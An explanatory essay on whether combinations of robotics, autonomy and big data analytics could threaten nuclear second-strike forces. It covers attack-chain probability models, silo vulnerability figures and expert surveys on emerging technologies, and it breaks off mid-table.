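# How Combinations of Robotics, Autonomy and Big Data Analytics Could Affect Nuclear Stability

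## Nuclear stability and the technologies in question

Nuclear stability, often called strategic stability, exists when no nuclear-armed state has reason to strike first or build up its forces for fear that a rival could disarm it. It depends on second-strike forces, which are nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, and on leaders having enough time to judge what is happening before they act. Military planners and scholars now ask whether robotics, autonomy and the automated analysis of very large datasets could weaken either condition, particularly when a military uses them together.

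### Why a disarming strike has been so hard

Nuclear deterrence works by making an attack pointless, because the attacker can expect devastating retaliation. An attacker could avoid retaliation only through a disarming strike, which would destroy the victim's nuclear forces before the victim could use them. Strategists use the term "counterforce" for any attack on nuclear forces rather than cities, whether the attacker uses nuclear or non-nuclear weapons.

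In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), the political scientist Daryl Press gives three physical reasons why a disarming strike is difficult. Nuclear weapons are small, so their owner can hide them. Each is so destructive that an attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of them. Missile defences are imperfect, so the weapons that survive will probably reach their targets.

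If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 nuclear missile launchers, an average of five would survive. That would be a crushing victory in a conventional battle, but each surviving launcher could destroy a city. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is roughly 0.6 per cent.

Experts disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Optimists, as Press calls them, hold that even a small chance of losing a couple of cities will deter almost any rational leader, so a fairly vulnerable arsenal still protects its owner. Pessimists reply that deterrence has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war, so retaliation should be certain and very large. Nearly all nuclear-armed governments have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. A technology that reduces the expected number of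 surviving weapons from fifty to five might therefore matter a great deal to a defence ministry, even if an optimist thought it changed nothing.

Deterrence also requires more than weapons that can survive an attack. The strategic studies scholar James Johnson argues in *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the opponent must believe that the defender can and will retaliate, understand the threat, and weigh the consequences in a broadly rational way. A new sensor or weapon can therefore disturb deterrence by changing what leaders believe about a force, even if the force is as safe as before.

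### Crises and arms races

Vulnerable nuclear forces weaken crisis stability, which depends on how much pressure states feel to strike first once a crisis or war has begun. A state that doubts its mobile missiles would survive an attack on their bases may send them out to hide as tension rises. Its rival sees the missiles leaving, cannot tell whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack, and knows that its chance of destroying them shrinks by the hour. Both governments then have a reason to act early, even if neither wanted a war.

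Stability against arms racing concerns what governments do in peacetime. A government that expects its forces to become easier to find may build more of them, keep them on higher alert, or try to threaten its rival's forces in the same way. For years, as Press notes, China kept a vulnerable arsenal and considered assured retaliation unnecessary. It has since been building a force meant to guarantee retaliation. By January 2026 it had more launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles than either Russia or the United States, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Press links the change to China's growing power and activity abroad, so the build-up may not be due to fear of new sensors alone.

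Measures that improve either crisis stability or arms race stability can weaken the other. For example, extra missiles make a disarming strike harder, which should calm a crisis, but a neighbouring state may see them as a larger threat and build more missiles of its own.

### How nuclear forces survive

States protect nuclear weapons by hardening, concealment and movement. Hardening means placing a missile in a reinforced underground silo, or a command post in a bunker, so that only a very close explosion will destroy it. Concealment keeps an attacker from learning where the target is, and movement makes a known location go out of date. The difference matters to an attacker, who can strike a hidden bunker a month after finding it but must keep tracking a moving vehicle until a weapon arrives. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, treats concealment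 and movement as a single strategy. It also lists redundancy, which means having many weapons of several kinds so that no single method of attack defeats them all.

Hardening protects nuclear forces much less than it once did. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017, mainly because missiles had become more accurate. An attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would therefore have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. A second warhead per silo would reduce the 20 to about two if the two warheads fail independently, but more silos would survive if the warheads shared a fault, such as a guidance error. Silos can still force an attacker to use many warheads, but states with hardened forces now depend more on weapons that an opponent cannot locate.

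Each of the four main types of force relies on a different mixture of these protections:

- Silo-based missiles stand at fixed places that an opponent can map from satellite images. They rely on hardening and numbers, or on leaders firing them before the attacking warheads land.
- Mobile launchers are vehicles that carry, raise and fire a ballistic missile. They are soft targets, and they survive by leaving their garrisons and hiding.
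- Bombers are vulnerable on the ground and escape by dispersing or taking off in time. Crews can turn back after take-off, which gives leaders a way to signal alarm without committing themselves to an attack.
- Missile submarines carry nuclear ballistic missiles and survive by staying undetected at sea. Navies call them SSBNs. In port they are large, stationary and easy to find.

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their mix of these types varies widely. The table below gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. For the United States, Russia and China, the aircraft column includes only long-range bombers.

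| State | Warheads available for use | Land-based missile launchers | Aircraft | Missile submarines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324, in silos and mobile | 60 | 13 |
| United States | 3,700 | 400, all in silos | 65 | 14 |
| China | 620 | 775, in silos and mobile | 20 | 6 |
| France | 290 | none | 50 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | none | none | 4 |
| India | 190 | 88 | 48 | 4, of which perhaps 3 operational |
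| Pakistan | 170 | 126 | 36 | none |
| Israel | 90 | 50 | 50 | none |
| North Korea | 60 | 150 or more, very uncertain | none listed | none operational |

Launcher totals can mislead. China's 775 includes 300 launchers for the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and Kristensen and Korda think only a third of those launchers have a nuclear role. Pakistan stores its warheads away from their launchers, and China does the same with most of its own, so an attacker who struck before a crisis might aim at the storage sites instead. Britain normally has one submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads, and in peacetime that submarine is its entire second-strike force. An opponent able to follow it would achieve more than one who located a hundred Chinese launchers.

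Outsiders also know less about these forces than they used to. The New START treaty, under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

### What each technology contributes

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act physically in them. In this field it mostly means uncrewed aircraft, ships and underwater vehicles, which can go where people cannot stay. Press cites drones that circle for long periods outside an opponent's airspace and uncrewed submersibles that operate near or inside its waters. A machine that remains in place can provide a continuous record, while a satellite passing overhead provides only a snapshot. Analysts can use the continuous record to learn a missile unit's peacetime habits and perhaps to follow the unit when it leaves its base.

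Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or selecting a target, without human direction at each step. It matters most where a human operator cannot stay in contact with the machine, for example under water, where radio signals fade quickly, or in the air when an opponent is jamming communications. It also allows many vehicles to coordinate as a drone swarm. Autonomy does not require recent advances in AI. The American Patriot and THAAD missile defence systems can already track and engage targets without human intervention, as Johnson points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, although they cannot monitor and improve their own performance.

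Big data analytics uses software to sort and combine large volumes of data, from sensors and other sources, to find patterns that people would miss or find too late. Modern surveillance produces far more images, radio intercepts and sound recordings than analysts can examine. For example, a radar return on a forest road may mean little by itself, but it may help locate a launcher when combined with a burst of radio traffic and a reading from a ground sensor near the same road.

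Artificial intelligence is harder to define. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) uses the term as a catch-all for computational techniques that solve problems "that had previously yielded only to human cognition". Most current systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. AI overlaps with the other categories because it can help an analytics system recognise a launcher in an image and help an underwater vehicle decide where to search. *Emerging Technologies* (Manning, 2020) describes AI, big data and robotics as converging technologies, and AI itself as data plus algorithms.

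The need for training examples is also a weakness. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, a contributor to Boulanin's volume, points out that many important military problems have little training data and are poorly suited to computer simulation. A nuclear force scattering under the threat of imminent attack is surely one of them. Press, by contrast, expects algorithms to improve as they learn from more recorded signatures of submarines and launchers. He acknowledges a dispute over whether AI will help the hiding side equally by improving deception, but argues that either way, commanders of nuclear forces will lose confidence that their forces can survive an attack.

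None of these technologies achieves much alone, because an attacker needs a whole attack chain (finding, identifying, tracking, reaching and destroying each target), and a gain at one step is easily lost at the next. Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile launcher at a crossroads, and the launcher then drives off at 40 kilometres an hour. If an analyst does not see the image for an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 40 kilometres, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. Software that recognises the launcher within a minute reduces the area to less than 1.5 square kilometres. But if the nearest suitable weapon needs an hour to arrive, and no sensor tracks the launcher in the meantime, the area grows back to about 5,000 square kilometres.

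Lieber and Press recall that in the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had plenty of aircraft and bombs but enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. They argue that radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and faster processing would now put the United States in a much better position to find such missiles, though they still call the search for mobile forces a major challenge.

### Where the question came from

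John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, also writing in Boulanin's volume, traces nuclear planners' interest in automation to the 1960s, when both superpowers hoped that computers would speed up their command systems and give leaders more time for critical decisions. During the Cold War, the superpowers also closely studied how each new military capability would affect the nuclear balance, according to Sheena Chestnut Greitens in *The Elusive Search for Strategic Stability* (2026).

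This grouping of technologies owes much to American defence policy. The US Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018) listed "big data" analytics, artificial intelligence, autonomy and robotics alongside advanced computing, directed energy, hypersonics and biotechnology as the means to "fight and win the wars of the future". The passage dealt with military advantage in general, not nuclear stability, and its main concern was that rivals could buy much of the same technology from commercial firms. Sensors and software bought for conventional warfare can nonetheless help an armed force search for nuclear weapons.

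Johnson's book *Artificial intelligence and the future of warfare* (2021) examines how AI, robotics and autonomy, cyber operations, drone swarms, big data analytics and quantum communications might affect stability between nuclear-armed states, especially China and the United States. In his earlier article, he argued that AI in isolation was unlikely to transform strategy, but he expected it to strengthen existing non-nuclear weapons, particularly those useful for counterforce, and to shorten decision time. On that view, an assessment of AI has to start with the weapons and sensors it would support. SIPRI (2025) likewise warned that autonomy in a system with counterforce potential could threaten second-strike forces even when no nuclear weapon system contains any AI.

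### Three routes to instability

The editors' introduction to the Texas National Security Review's spring 2026 roundtable, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin 2026), defines strategic stability as rivals deterring one another and having no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Boulanin uses a slightly different definition from the physicist Pavel Podvig, in which states are confident that no adversary can undermine their nuclear deterrent. Podvig's definition gives more weight to belief. If a government wrongly thought its submarines had become visible, the situation would no longer be stable under his definition, and that government might then take steps that give its rivals real cause for alarm.

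Trinkunas and Lin describe three ways new technologies could produce instability. One is by creating an incentive to attack first. Non-nuclear weapons may become able to do what once required nuclear ones, such as crippling an opponent's ability to retaliate. An attacker might expect the victim to hesitate to answer a non-nuclear strike with nuclear weapons, even after losing much of its arsenal. Their example combines AI-enabled global surveillance, swarms of stealthy long-range autonomous vehicles and very fast munitions. They claim only that this combination could put mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk", not that it could disarm a major power.

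The spread of these capabilities to more states could also weaken nuclear stability. Classic deterrence theory assumed two rivals watching each other. When there are several, a state that improves its surveillance to deter one opponent may unintentionally frighten another, and a stable balance between two states does not ensure stability among the rest.

Finally, these technologies could affect nuclear stability through leaders' judgment. Faster weapons and more data leave leaders less time to think, and people tend to rely on mental shortcuts when rushed. Leaders who lack experience with a new system may dismiss a sound warning or trust a faulty one because a machine produced it. They may also misread an attack on satellites or communications that nuclear and conventional forces share, an overlap known as entanglement.

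The same introduction also gives reasons these technologies could support stability. Defenders can feed false data to surveillance networks, and an attacker who suspects deception may doubt that a first strike would work. Good analysis may help leaders distinguish a real threat from noise, and accurate non-nuclear weapons may let them respond without crossing the nuclear threshold. Trinkunas and Lin note that both sides in the Ukraine war have used drones, cyber operations and long-range precision weapons extensively, and that this has so far not contributed to nuclear escalation. The war is weak evidence about a disarming strike, however, since Ukraine has no nuclear arsenal and could not hope to eliminate Russia's. Most of the roundtable's contributors remain pessimistic about the short to medium term.

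## How to test whether a combination threatens a nuclear force

A combination of technologies endangers a nuclear force if an attack that used them would leave too few weapons for retaliation, or if either government believes that it would. An analyst can examine such a claim in six steps:

1. Name the force. The test needs a particular attacker, a particular set of weapons and a particular moment, such as 100 mobile launchers that have left their garrisons in a crisis.
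2. Write down the attack chain. The attacker must find, identify, track, reach and destroy each target. Note which technology helps with which step, and which steps nothing new would help.
3. Estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. This will usually be a range. Press doubts that anyone outside a few offices in the Pentagon can measure the current balance precisely, and thinks that even Russia and China are probably unsure how survivable their own forces are.
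4. Find the weakest step, since the attack as a whole cannot succeed more often than that step does.
5. Count the survivors. Work out the average number, and also the chance that very few or none survive.
6. Ask what both sides believe about the result. A government may fear for a force that is in fact safe, or trust one that an opponent has already learned to find.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker faces 100 mobile launchers and has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of the five steps. Assume for now that the steps are independent, so the result of one step, or of the attack on one launcher, doesn't affect any other. The chance of destroying a given launcher is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 per cent. On average, the attacker destroys about 59 launchers and 41 survive.

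A new sensor then raises the chance of tracking a launcher from 90 to 99 per cent, which removes nine tenths of the tracking failures. But the chance of destroying a launcher rises only to 65 per cent, so about 35 per cent of launchers still survive. The table shows what happens as the attacker improves the other steps by the same amount.

| Steps at 99 per cent (the rest at 90) | Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors |
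|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 41 |
| One | 65% | 35 |
| Two | 71% | 29 |
| Three | 79% | 21 |
| Four | 86% | 14 |
| Five | 95% | 5 |

The first improvement reduces the number of survivors by about six, while the fifth reduces it by nearly nine, almost two thirds of those that remained. Each improvement reduces the number of survivors by more when the other steps are already reliable, so combinations matter more than single advances. Press reaches a similar conclusion without this model. He thinks it likely that no single trend in accuracy, sensing or missile defence will be transformative, but that together they challenge old assumptions about deterrence.

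Even if each of the five steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance of destroying all 100 launchers is only about 0.7 per cent. The attacker has to complete 500 steps, five for each launcher, and a single failure leaves a launcher intact. An even chance of destroying them all would require a success rate of about 99.86 per cent at every step.

A single advance can still matter a great deal if it improves a very weak step. If tracking works only half the time and each of the other four steps works 99 per cent of the time, about 52 of 100 launchers survive. Raising the success rate of tracking to 90 per cent reduces that to about 14, whereas making one of the other steps perfect reduces it by less than one.

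### Shared failures and shared successes

The steps are rarely independent. An attacker might use the same satellites, communications network and recognition software against every launcher. If the software misclassifies a launcher under a certain camouflage as a lorry, it will probably do so wherever crews use that camouflage.

Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, explain the difference using missile accuracy. Some errors vary at random from one warhead to the next, so they largely average out in an attack with 2,000 warheads. Other errors are systematic. If the attacker's maps place a field of silos 20 metres too far south, every warhead aimed at that field will tend to miss in the same direction by the same distance. The attack provides "only a single trial" of an error that a whole group of warheads shares, so a large error is much harder to rule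 out.

In the worked example, the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of success at each step. If each step instead either works against all 100 launchers or fails against all of them, the average number of survivors is still about five, but there is a 95 per cent chance that no launcher survives and a 5 per cent chance that all 100 do. The average is therefore little help in judging the danger unless the analyst also knows how strongly the outcomes for different launchers are correlated.

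The odds change this much only if all five steps are shared. If only tracking is shared, the chance that no launcher survives rises from 0.7 per cent to about 1.8 per cent. If four steps are shared, it rises only to about 35 per cent, because the remaining step can still fail separately against each launcher.

A single development can also improve several steps of an attack at once. Govind Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make it practical to build systems that find submarines and mobile launchers, guide missiles more precisely and intercept the missiles that survive. If so, an analyst who modeled improvements in one step while holding the others constant would underestimate the threat. The argument holds only if AI also makes large space systems much cheaper and the attacker can field all of these systems at scale.

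Bunn and Tsipis also show how quickly an impressive estimate can shrink. They examined a Soviet attack with two warheads on each of the 1,000 silos that held American Minuteman missiles:

- With perfectly reliable weapons, the attack would destroy 86 per cent of the silos.
- If a quarter of the weapons failed, it would destroy 72 per cent.
- The first explosions would throw up dust and debris that could destroy or deflect later warheads, an effect known as fratricide. Even light fratricide reduced the result to 65 per cent.
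- If accuracy, reliability, explosive power and the strength of the silos all turned out somewhat worse for the attacker than expected, it fell to 45 per cent.
- A systematic aiming error of about 280 metres on top of this would leave it at 31 per cent.

If the attacker left several minutes between two waves to let the debris settle, the defender could also launch missiles that the first wave had missed before the second arrived. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that the United States had greatly exaggerated the threat to its silos. But they warned that the silos might not stay this safe, because warheads twice as accurate would destroy more than 80 per cent of them even with some fratricide and bad luck.

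### How accuracy improved the last step

Missiles have become much more accurate. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that deterrence depended for decades on disarming strikes being impossible, and that technological change is now making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. Their case is strongest for the last step of the attack chain, when the target is a silo at a known location.

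The standard formula for the chance that a working warhead destroys a silo is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

CEP, or circular error probable, is the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. A common approximation for R, in metres, is:

R ≈ 485 × ∛(Y/H)

Y is the warhead's explosive yield in kilotons, and H is the blast pressure the silo can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi).

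If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. Halving the CEP raises this to 94 per cent, because the formula squares the ratio of lethal radius to CEP. The attacker would need eight times the yield to achieve the same result without improving the CEP, because the lethal radius grows with the cube root of yield.

Press gives figures for a 335-kiloton warhead on an American Minuteman III missile, aimed at a Russian silo that can withstand 3,000 psi. The lethal radius is about 234 metres. With the missile's 1985 CEP of 183 metres, a working warhead has a 68 per cent chance of destroying the silo. With today's CEP of about 120 metres, the chance is 93 per cent.

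Press estimates that two warheads had about a 79 per cent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance today. In an attack on 100 silos, the average number of silos surviving would fall from 21 to four. The formula gives the same figure for 1985 if 80 per cent of warheads work. At that reliability, it gives 93 per cent for the newer missile. Better fuzes, which Press considers roughly equal to a further 40 per cent improvement in accuracy, would raise that to 96 per cent.

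More accuracy would not help beyond that point. If each of the two warheads has a 20 per cent chance of failing, both will fail 4 per cent of the time, however accurate they are. Reliability is then the weakest part of the last step, and the attacker can compensate by sending more warheads.

Fratricide used to limit planners to two warheads per silo, because a near miss could leave the silo intact and raise debris that shielded it from the next warhead. Lieber and Press argue that this problem has largely disappeared, because modern warheads either destroy the silo or fail to arrive. If warheads are 80 per cent reliable and, as before, fail independently, a third warhead would raise the chance of destroying a silo to 99.2 per cent.

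Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, calculate that a tenfold improvement in accuracy would also let an attacker destroy the same silo with a thousandth of the explosive yield. They expect the necessary guidance to become practical within 10 to 20 years. With these smaller yields, an attack on American silos might kill 10,000 to 40,000 people instead of one to seven million, which could make such an attack seem more plausible to a government considering it. An attack on the whole American force would still kill several million people, because bomber bases and deeply buried command posts would require large warheads.

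Lieber and Press had already made a broader claim in 2006, when they modelled an American first strike on Russia, which they regarded as the hardest case. They used the same kinds of model that had once shown such an attack to be hopeless, and the results now suggested that it could destroy even Russia's large arsenal. Lieber and Press (2016) explain in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that they meant to show that the old assumption of stalemate no longer held everywhere, and that other nuclear-armed states could acquire the necessary technology.

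### What critics dispute

The main objections concern finding and tracking. In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) accepts that hardening now offers less protection and that the trend favours attackers. But he points out that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War evidence about Soviet submarines. That evidence shows how vulnerable submarines once were and could become, but not how vulnerable they are now.

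Ludvik raises a similar problem with Lieber and Press's evidence on mobile launchers. Lieber and Press mapped how much of North Korea's road network remote sensors could cover, but acknowledged in a footnote that the results did not carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas argue that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for judging America's missile submarines vulnerable, and that this casts doubt on whether a new era of counterforce has emerged against the United States.

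These objections are strong. Mobile launchers and submarines are soft targets, so they are easy to destroy once found. If an attacker can track only half of a country's launchers, at least half will survive even if every weapon hits its target. The accuracy figures show that silos have become vulnerable, and a state that relies mainly on silos should take those figures seriously. For a force that depends on concealment, an analyst needs separate evidence about the earlier steps, such as tracking.

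Lieber and Press accepted in their 2016 article that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given enough time and motivation, so they do not claim that the change is irreversible. They disagree with their critics mostly about how difficult protecting these forces has become, and about how safe forces that rely on concealment are in the meantime.

### How much retaliation is enough

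The next step after estimating the number of survivors is to decide whether it is low enough to count as a threat. The optimists and pessimists described earlier would disagree. The political scientist Avery Goldstein, whom Press quotes to represent the optimists, wrote that nuclear-armed states need not convince an aggressor that retaliation is certain or even likely, "only that it is possible".

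Press distinguishes four positions in this debate. The table applies them to the attacker with a 99 per cent chance of success at each step. On average, five launchers survive in both cases.

| Position | What deterrence requires | If failures are independent | If all failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential deterrence | Any possibility of retaliation | Deterrence holds | Deterrence holds |
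| Minimum deterrence | A plausible chance of retaliation | Deterrence holds | Doubtful, with a 5 per cent chance of retaliation |
| Assured retaliation | Near-certain retaliation, though a few weapons are enough | Probably holds, if the survivors can fire and reach their targets | Deterrence fails |
| Assured destruction | Near-certain retaliation on a massive scale | Deterrence fails | Deterrence fails |

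In the independent case, there is about a 13 per cent chance that two or fewer launchers survive. An advocate of assured retaliation might therefore worry about missile defences that can intercept a handful of missiles, even though at least one launcher almost always survives the attack.

The historical record partly supports the optimists. Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming attacks on small nuclear arsenals several times, but that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike has ended in one. It is hard to know how much nuclear deterrence contributed to this. Ludvik mainly emphasizes the fear of conventional war, but also mentions alliances, norms and geography.

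Pessimists worry more about situations that the record hardly covers. A government already fighting a conventional war may come to believe that its opponent is about to use nuclear weapons. It would then compare a disarming strike with the attack it expects, and might accept losses it would never have risked in peacetime. Lieber and Press think such a government could be strongly tempted to strike.

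An analyst can use the test without settling this dispute, but should say which threshold applies. For arms racing, the threshold is the defender's own standard, since the defender decides whether to build more weapons. Nearly all nuclear-armed governments set that standard high, so a combination can provoke a build-up long before an attack would make sense. For the risk of a deliberate attack, the threshold is the loss the attacker would accept, which for most leaders in peacetime is very little.

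The two governments will also estimate the number of survivors differently. Defence planners tend to assume an enemy's weapons work well, but Bunn and Tsipis argue that an attacker must always ask, "What is the worst plausible outcome?" In their example, a cautious American planner might expect only 140 of the 1,000 silos to survive, while a cautious Soviet planner might expect 690. Both estimates are reasonable, and together they could produce an arms race even if neither side intends to attack.

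### Common errors

Militaries use sensors in combination, so testing one by itself can understate the threat to a nuclear force. During the Cold War, the United States studied its opponent's habits in peacetime, concentrated several kinds of sensor on important routes and practised following the forces that passed through. A sensor that could not search an ocean might still be useful at a narrow strait. Press complains that arms control advocates often dwell on the limitations of a first-generation sensor, or model it separately, and conclude that it cannot find mobile forces. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and treat an advance in one step as if it had improved the whole chain.

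An analyst should check how many of each system are in service and whether crews have used them in realistic conditions, because some assessments treat prototypes as deployed forces. Fetter and Sankaran judged in 2024 that uncrewed combat aircraft designed to penetrate air defences were still at an early experimental stage, and that new drones for tracking submarines were still unproven in operational use. Some of these systems may have advanced since then. A successful trial against one cooperative target is weak evidence that a system could find 100 launchers at once, in bad weather, while the other side is jamming communications.

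A system's performance in tests can differ greatly from its performance in actual use. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2021 Defense One article by Patrick Tucker about a US Air Force targeting system whose apparent success rate was 90 per cent, when the true figure was closer to 25 per cent. If the identification step in the worked example performed that badly and the other four stayed at 90 per cent, about 84 launchers would survive instead of 41. Newer software may do much better, but its developers would also find it hard to test against an opponent trying to hide. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that advanced missiles and cyber weapons have also performed differently in Ukraine than was predicted before the war.

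A third error is to ignore countermeasures. The attacker's chances at each step are multiplied together, which makes combinations powerful but also means that the defender needs to disrupt only one step. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of success at every step, and decoys then cut the chance of identification to 50 per cent, the average number of survivors rises from five to 52. Fetter and Sankaran doubt that any state could gain a lasting advantage over a technologically advanced rival, because the rival would look for ways to offset it.

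However, countermeasures take time and money, and the defender has to know which step its opponent has improved. A crisis could occur before the defender has responded. Ludvik expects that great powers can maintain highly survivable forces if they are willing to pay for them, but thinks smaller nuclear powers may be unable to keep up. The same sensors and weapons could therefore remain a problem for North Korea long after Russia has adapted to them.

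## Which combinations strategists fear most

Three surveys published between 2021 and 2025 asked experts to score technologies, one at a time, by their effect on nuclear stability. Evidence about combinations has to come from the respondents' written comments and the work of individual strategists.

### Favaro's four clusters

In *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (2021), a study for King's College London, Marina Favaro asked 61 experts which of ten technologies might, within ten years, push a crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear-armed state past the nuclear threshold. About 58 per cent of the experts came from policy and the rest from science and technology.

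Respondents answered fourteen questions about each technology they knew well. The impact score combined five of these:

- whether the technology could deliver or enable a disarming strike
- whether it would strengthen or erode nuclear command and control
- whether it would give leaders more or less time and awareness
- whether it would spread false information
- whether defences against it exist

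The feasibility score covered the barriers Britain would face in adopting the technology, such as cost, training, law and technical difficulty.

Favaro then used a machine learning method called k-means clustering to group technologies that received similar answers. The analyst chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm starts with that many centre points. It assigns each technology to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The algorithm produces groups but no reasons for them, so Favaro discussed the results with seven of the respondents. She named the four groups "distort", "compress", "thwart" and "illuminate".

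| Technology | Cluster | Impact | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic anti-satellite weapons | Compress | 3.84 | 2.68 |
| Satellite jamming and spoofing | Distort | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| Hypersonic missiles | Compress | 3.73 | 3.30 |
| Deepfakes | Distort | 3.71 | 3.62 |
| AI-powered cyber operations | Compress | 3.69 | 3.05 |
| Satellites that can approach other satellites | Compress | 3.58 | 3.29 |
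| Swarm robotics | Compress | 3.20 | 3.23 |
| Directed energy weapons | Thwart | 2.83 | 3.41 |
| AI for surveillance and reconnaissance | Illuminate | 2.75 | 3.74 |
| Small surveillance satellites | Illuminate | 2.44 | 4.29 |

The "distort" technologies could give leaders false information or cut off true information. One example is spoofing, which means broadcasting false signals that a receiver mistakes for a satellite's. Favaro concluded that this cluster was the most worrying because the experts thought its technologies would have a large effect and be fairly easy to adopt.

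The "compress" technologies could leave leaders less time to decide, or help an attacker strike first. Drone swarms could overwhelm air defences, and AI could search for weaknesses in computer networks and write code to exploit them. Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can often manoeuvre. Respondents judged them the most likely of the ten technologies to deliver or enable a disarming strike, and expected them to reduce decision time the most.

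Directed energy weapons, such as lasers and high-power microwaves, formed the "thwart" cluster by themselves because they might one day stop incoming missiles. The "illuminate" cluster contained small satellites and AI for analysing surveillance data. Most respondents hoped these would help leaders understand a crisis.

The "distort" cluster ranked above "compress" mainly because of feasibility. Its average feasibility score is 3.65, against 3.11 for "compress", while its average impact score is 3.73, against 3.61. Some of the feasibility gap reflects British circumstances. Respondents marked down AI-powered cyber operations partly because of training needs and the law of armed conflict, which might restrain another government less. An analyst studying a different attacker should therefore give more weight to the impact scores, which are nearly equal.

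The low scores for surveillance are harder to reconcile with the arguments of Press and of Lieber and Press, who treat better sensors as a central threat to mobile forces. The way respondents scored the technologies probably explains much of the difference. A satellite cannot destroy a launcher, so by itself it does little for a disarming strike, and the question about awareness concerned the side using the satellite. But if tracking is the attacker's weakest step, better sensors can sharply reduce the number of surviving launchers, so a technology that scores near the bottom of the list can still be what makes a combination dangerous.

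Favaro expected disruptive effects to come mostly from technologies used together. In her conclusion she singled out the pairing of "distort" with "compress", which would leave leaders with less reliable information and less time to check it.

The study has other limits. Favaro recruited respondents through professional networks, and each scored fewer than four technologies on average, so a typical score is based on about 23 people's answers. The study also doesn't account for future countermeasures, and its method can reproduce the excitement around a fashionable technology, a problem some respondents raised about hypersonic missiles. Favaro's own summary, *Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Stability* (Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, 2021), describes a modest aim, which was to get policymakers to stop treating emerging technologies as a single risk or taking one example to represent them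 all.

### A wider survey with a darker result

In *Negative Multiplicity*, Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022) extended the method to US-Russian and US-Chinese relations. In autumn 2021 they asked 30 experts to assess the military uses of twelve technologies up to 2040. The survey had 54 questions on each technology, many of them paired so that respondents could rate both its potential benefits and its potential harms. The questions covered arms racing, crisis stability and humanitarian principles, such as the duty to spare civilians.

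Respondents expected every technology to weaken at least one of the three, and six to weaken all three: anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed energy weapons, and AI in each of three uses (weapons, cyber operations and information warfare). Anti-satellite weapons had the worst balance of expected harm over help.

Anti-satellite weapons, AI for information warfare, directed energy weapons and hypersonic weapons scored worst for crisis stability. The clustering algorithm put all four in one group even though they have almost nothing in common technically. Favaro and colleagues concluded that governments that regulate one technology at a time may miss dangers that come from several at once.

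The respondents' comments show how the four might work together. An attacker could disable satellites so the victim could not see missiles coming. False information could divide the victim's advisers, and respondents thought it more likely to accompany a physical strike or cyber attack than to be used alone. Hypersonic weapons could destroy command posts deep inside the victim's country, and directed energy weapons could stop some of the missiles fired in retaliation. Respondents did not estimate the chance that all these parts would succeed in the same attack, which is what the test in the previous section requires.

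The experts were more hopeful about AI for command and surveillance. They expected it to strengthen both crisis stability and arms race stability, because clearer information could prevent escalation by mistake. Favaro and colleagues warned that this optimism may partly reflect who answered. All 30 experts came from Western Europe or North America, and many of the effects they considered stabilising came from making American or allied forces stronger. A Chinese officer responsible for hiding mobile launchers would have reason to see better American surveillance as destabilising.

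Directed energy weapons formed a separate, low-impact cluster in the 2021 study, but a year later they were among the four most worrying technologies for crisis stability. This suggests that a technology's exact place in such a ranking deserves little weight. It doesn't show that lasers had become more dangerous, because the questions, countries and respondents had all changed.

### The Hague survey of 2025

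*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), a report from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, surveyed 25 experts from a wider range of places: Europe, North America, East Asia, South Asia and South Africa. The experts scored five technologies from 1 to 5 for their effect on stability when used for particular military tasks. The table shows the percentage who gave a 4 or 5 for tasks involving a first strike or the disruption of command and control.

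| Task | Hypersonic weapons | Cyber | Directed energy | Space | AI |
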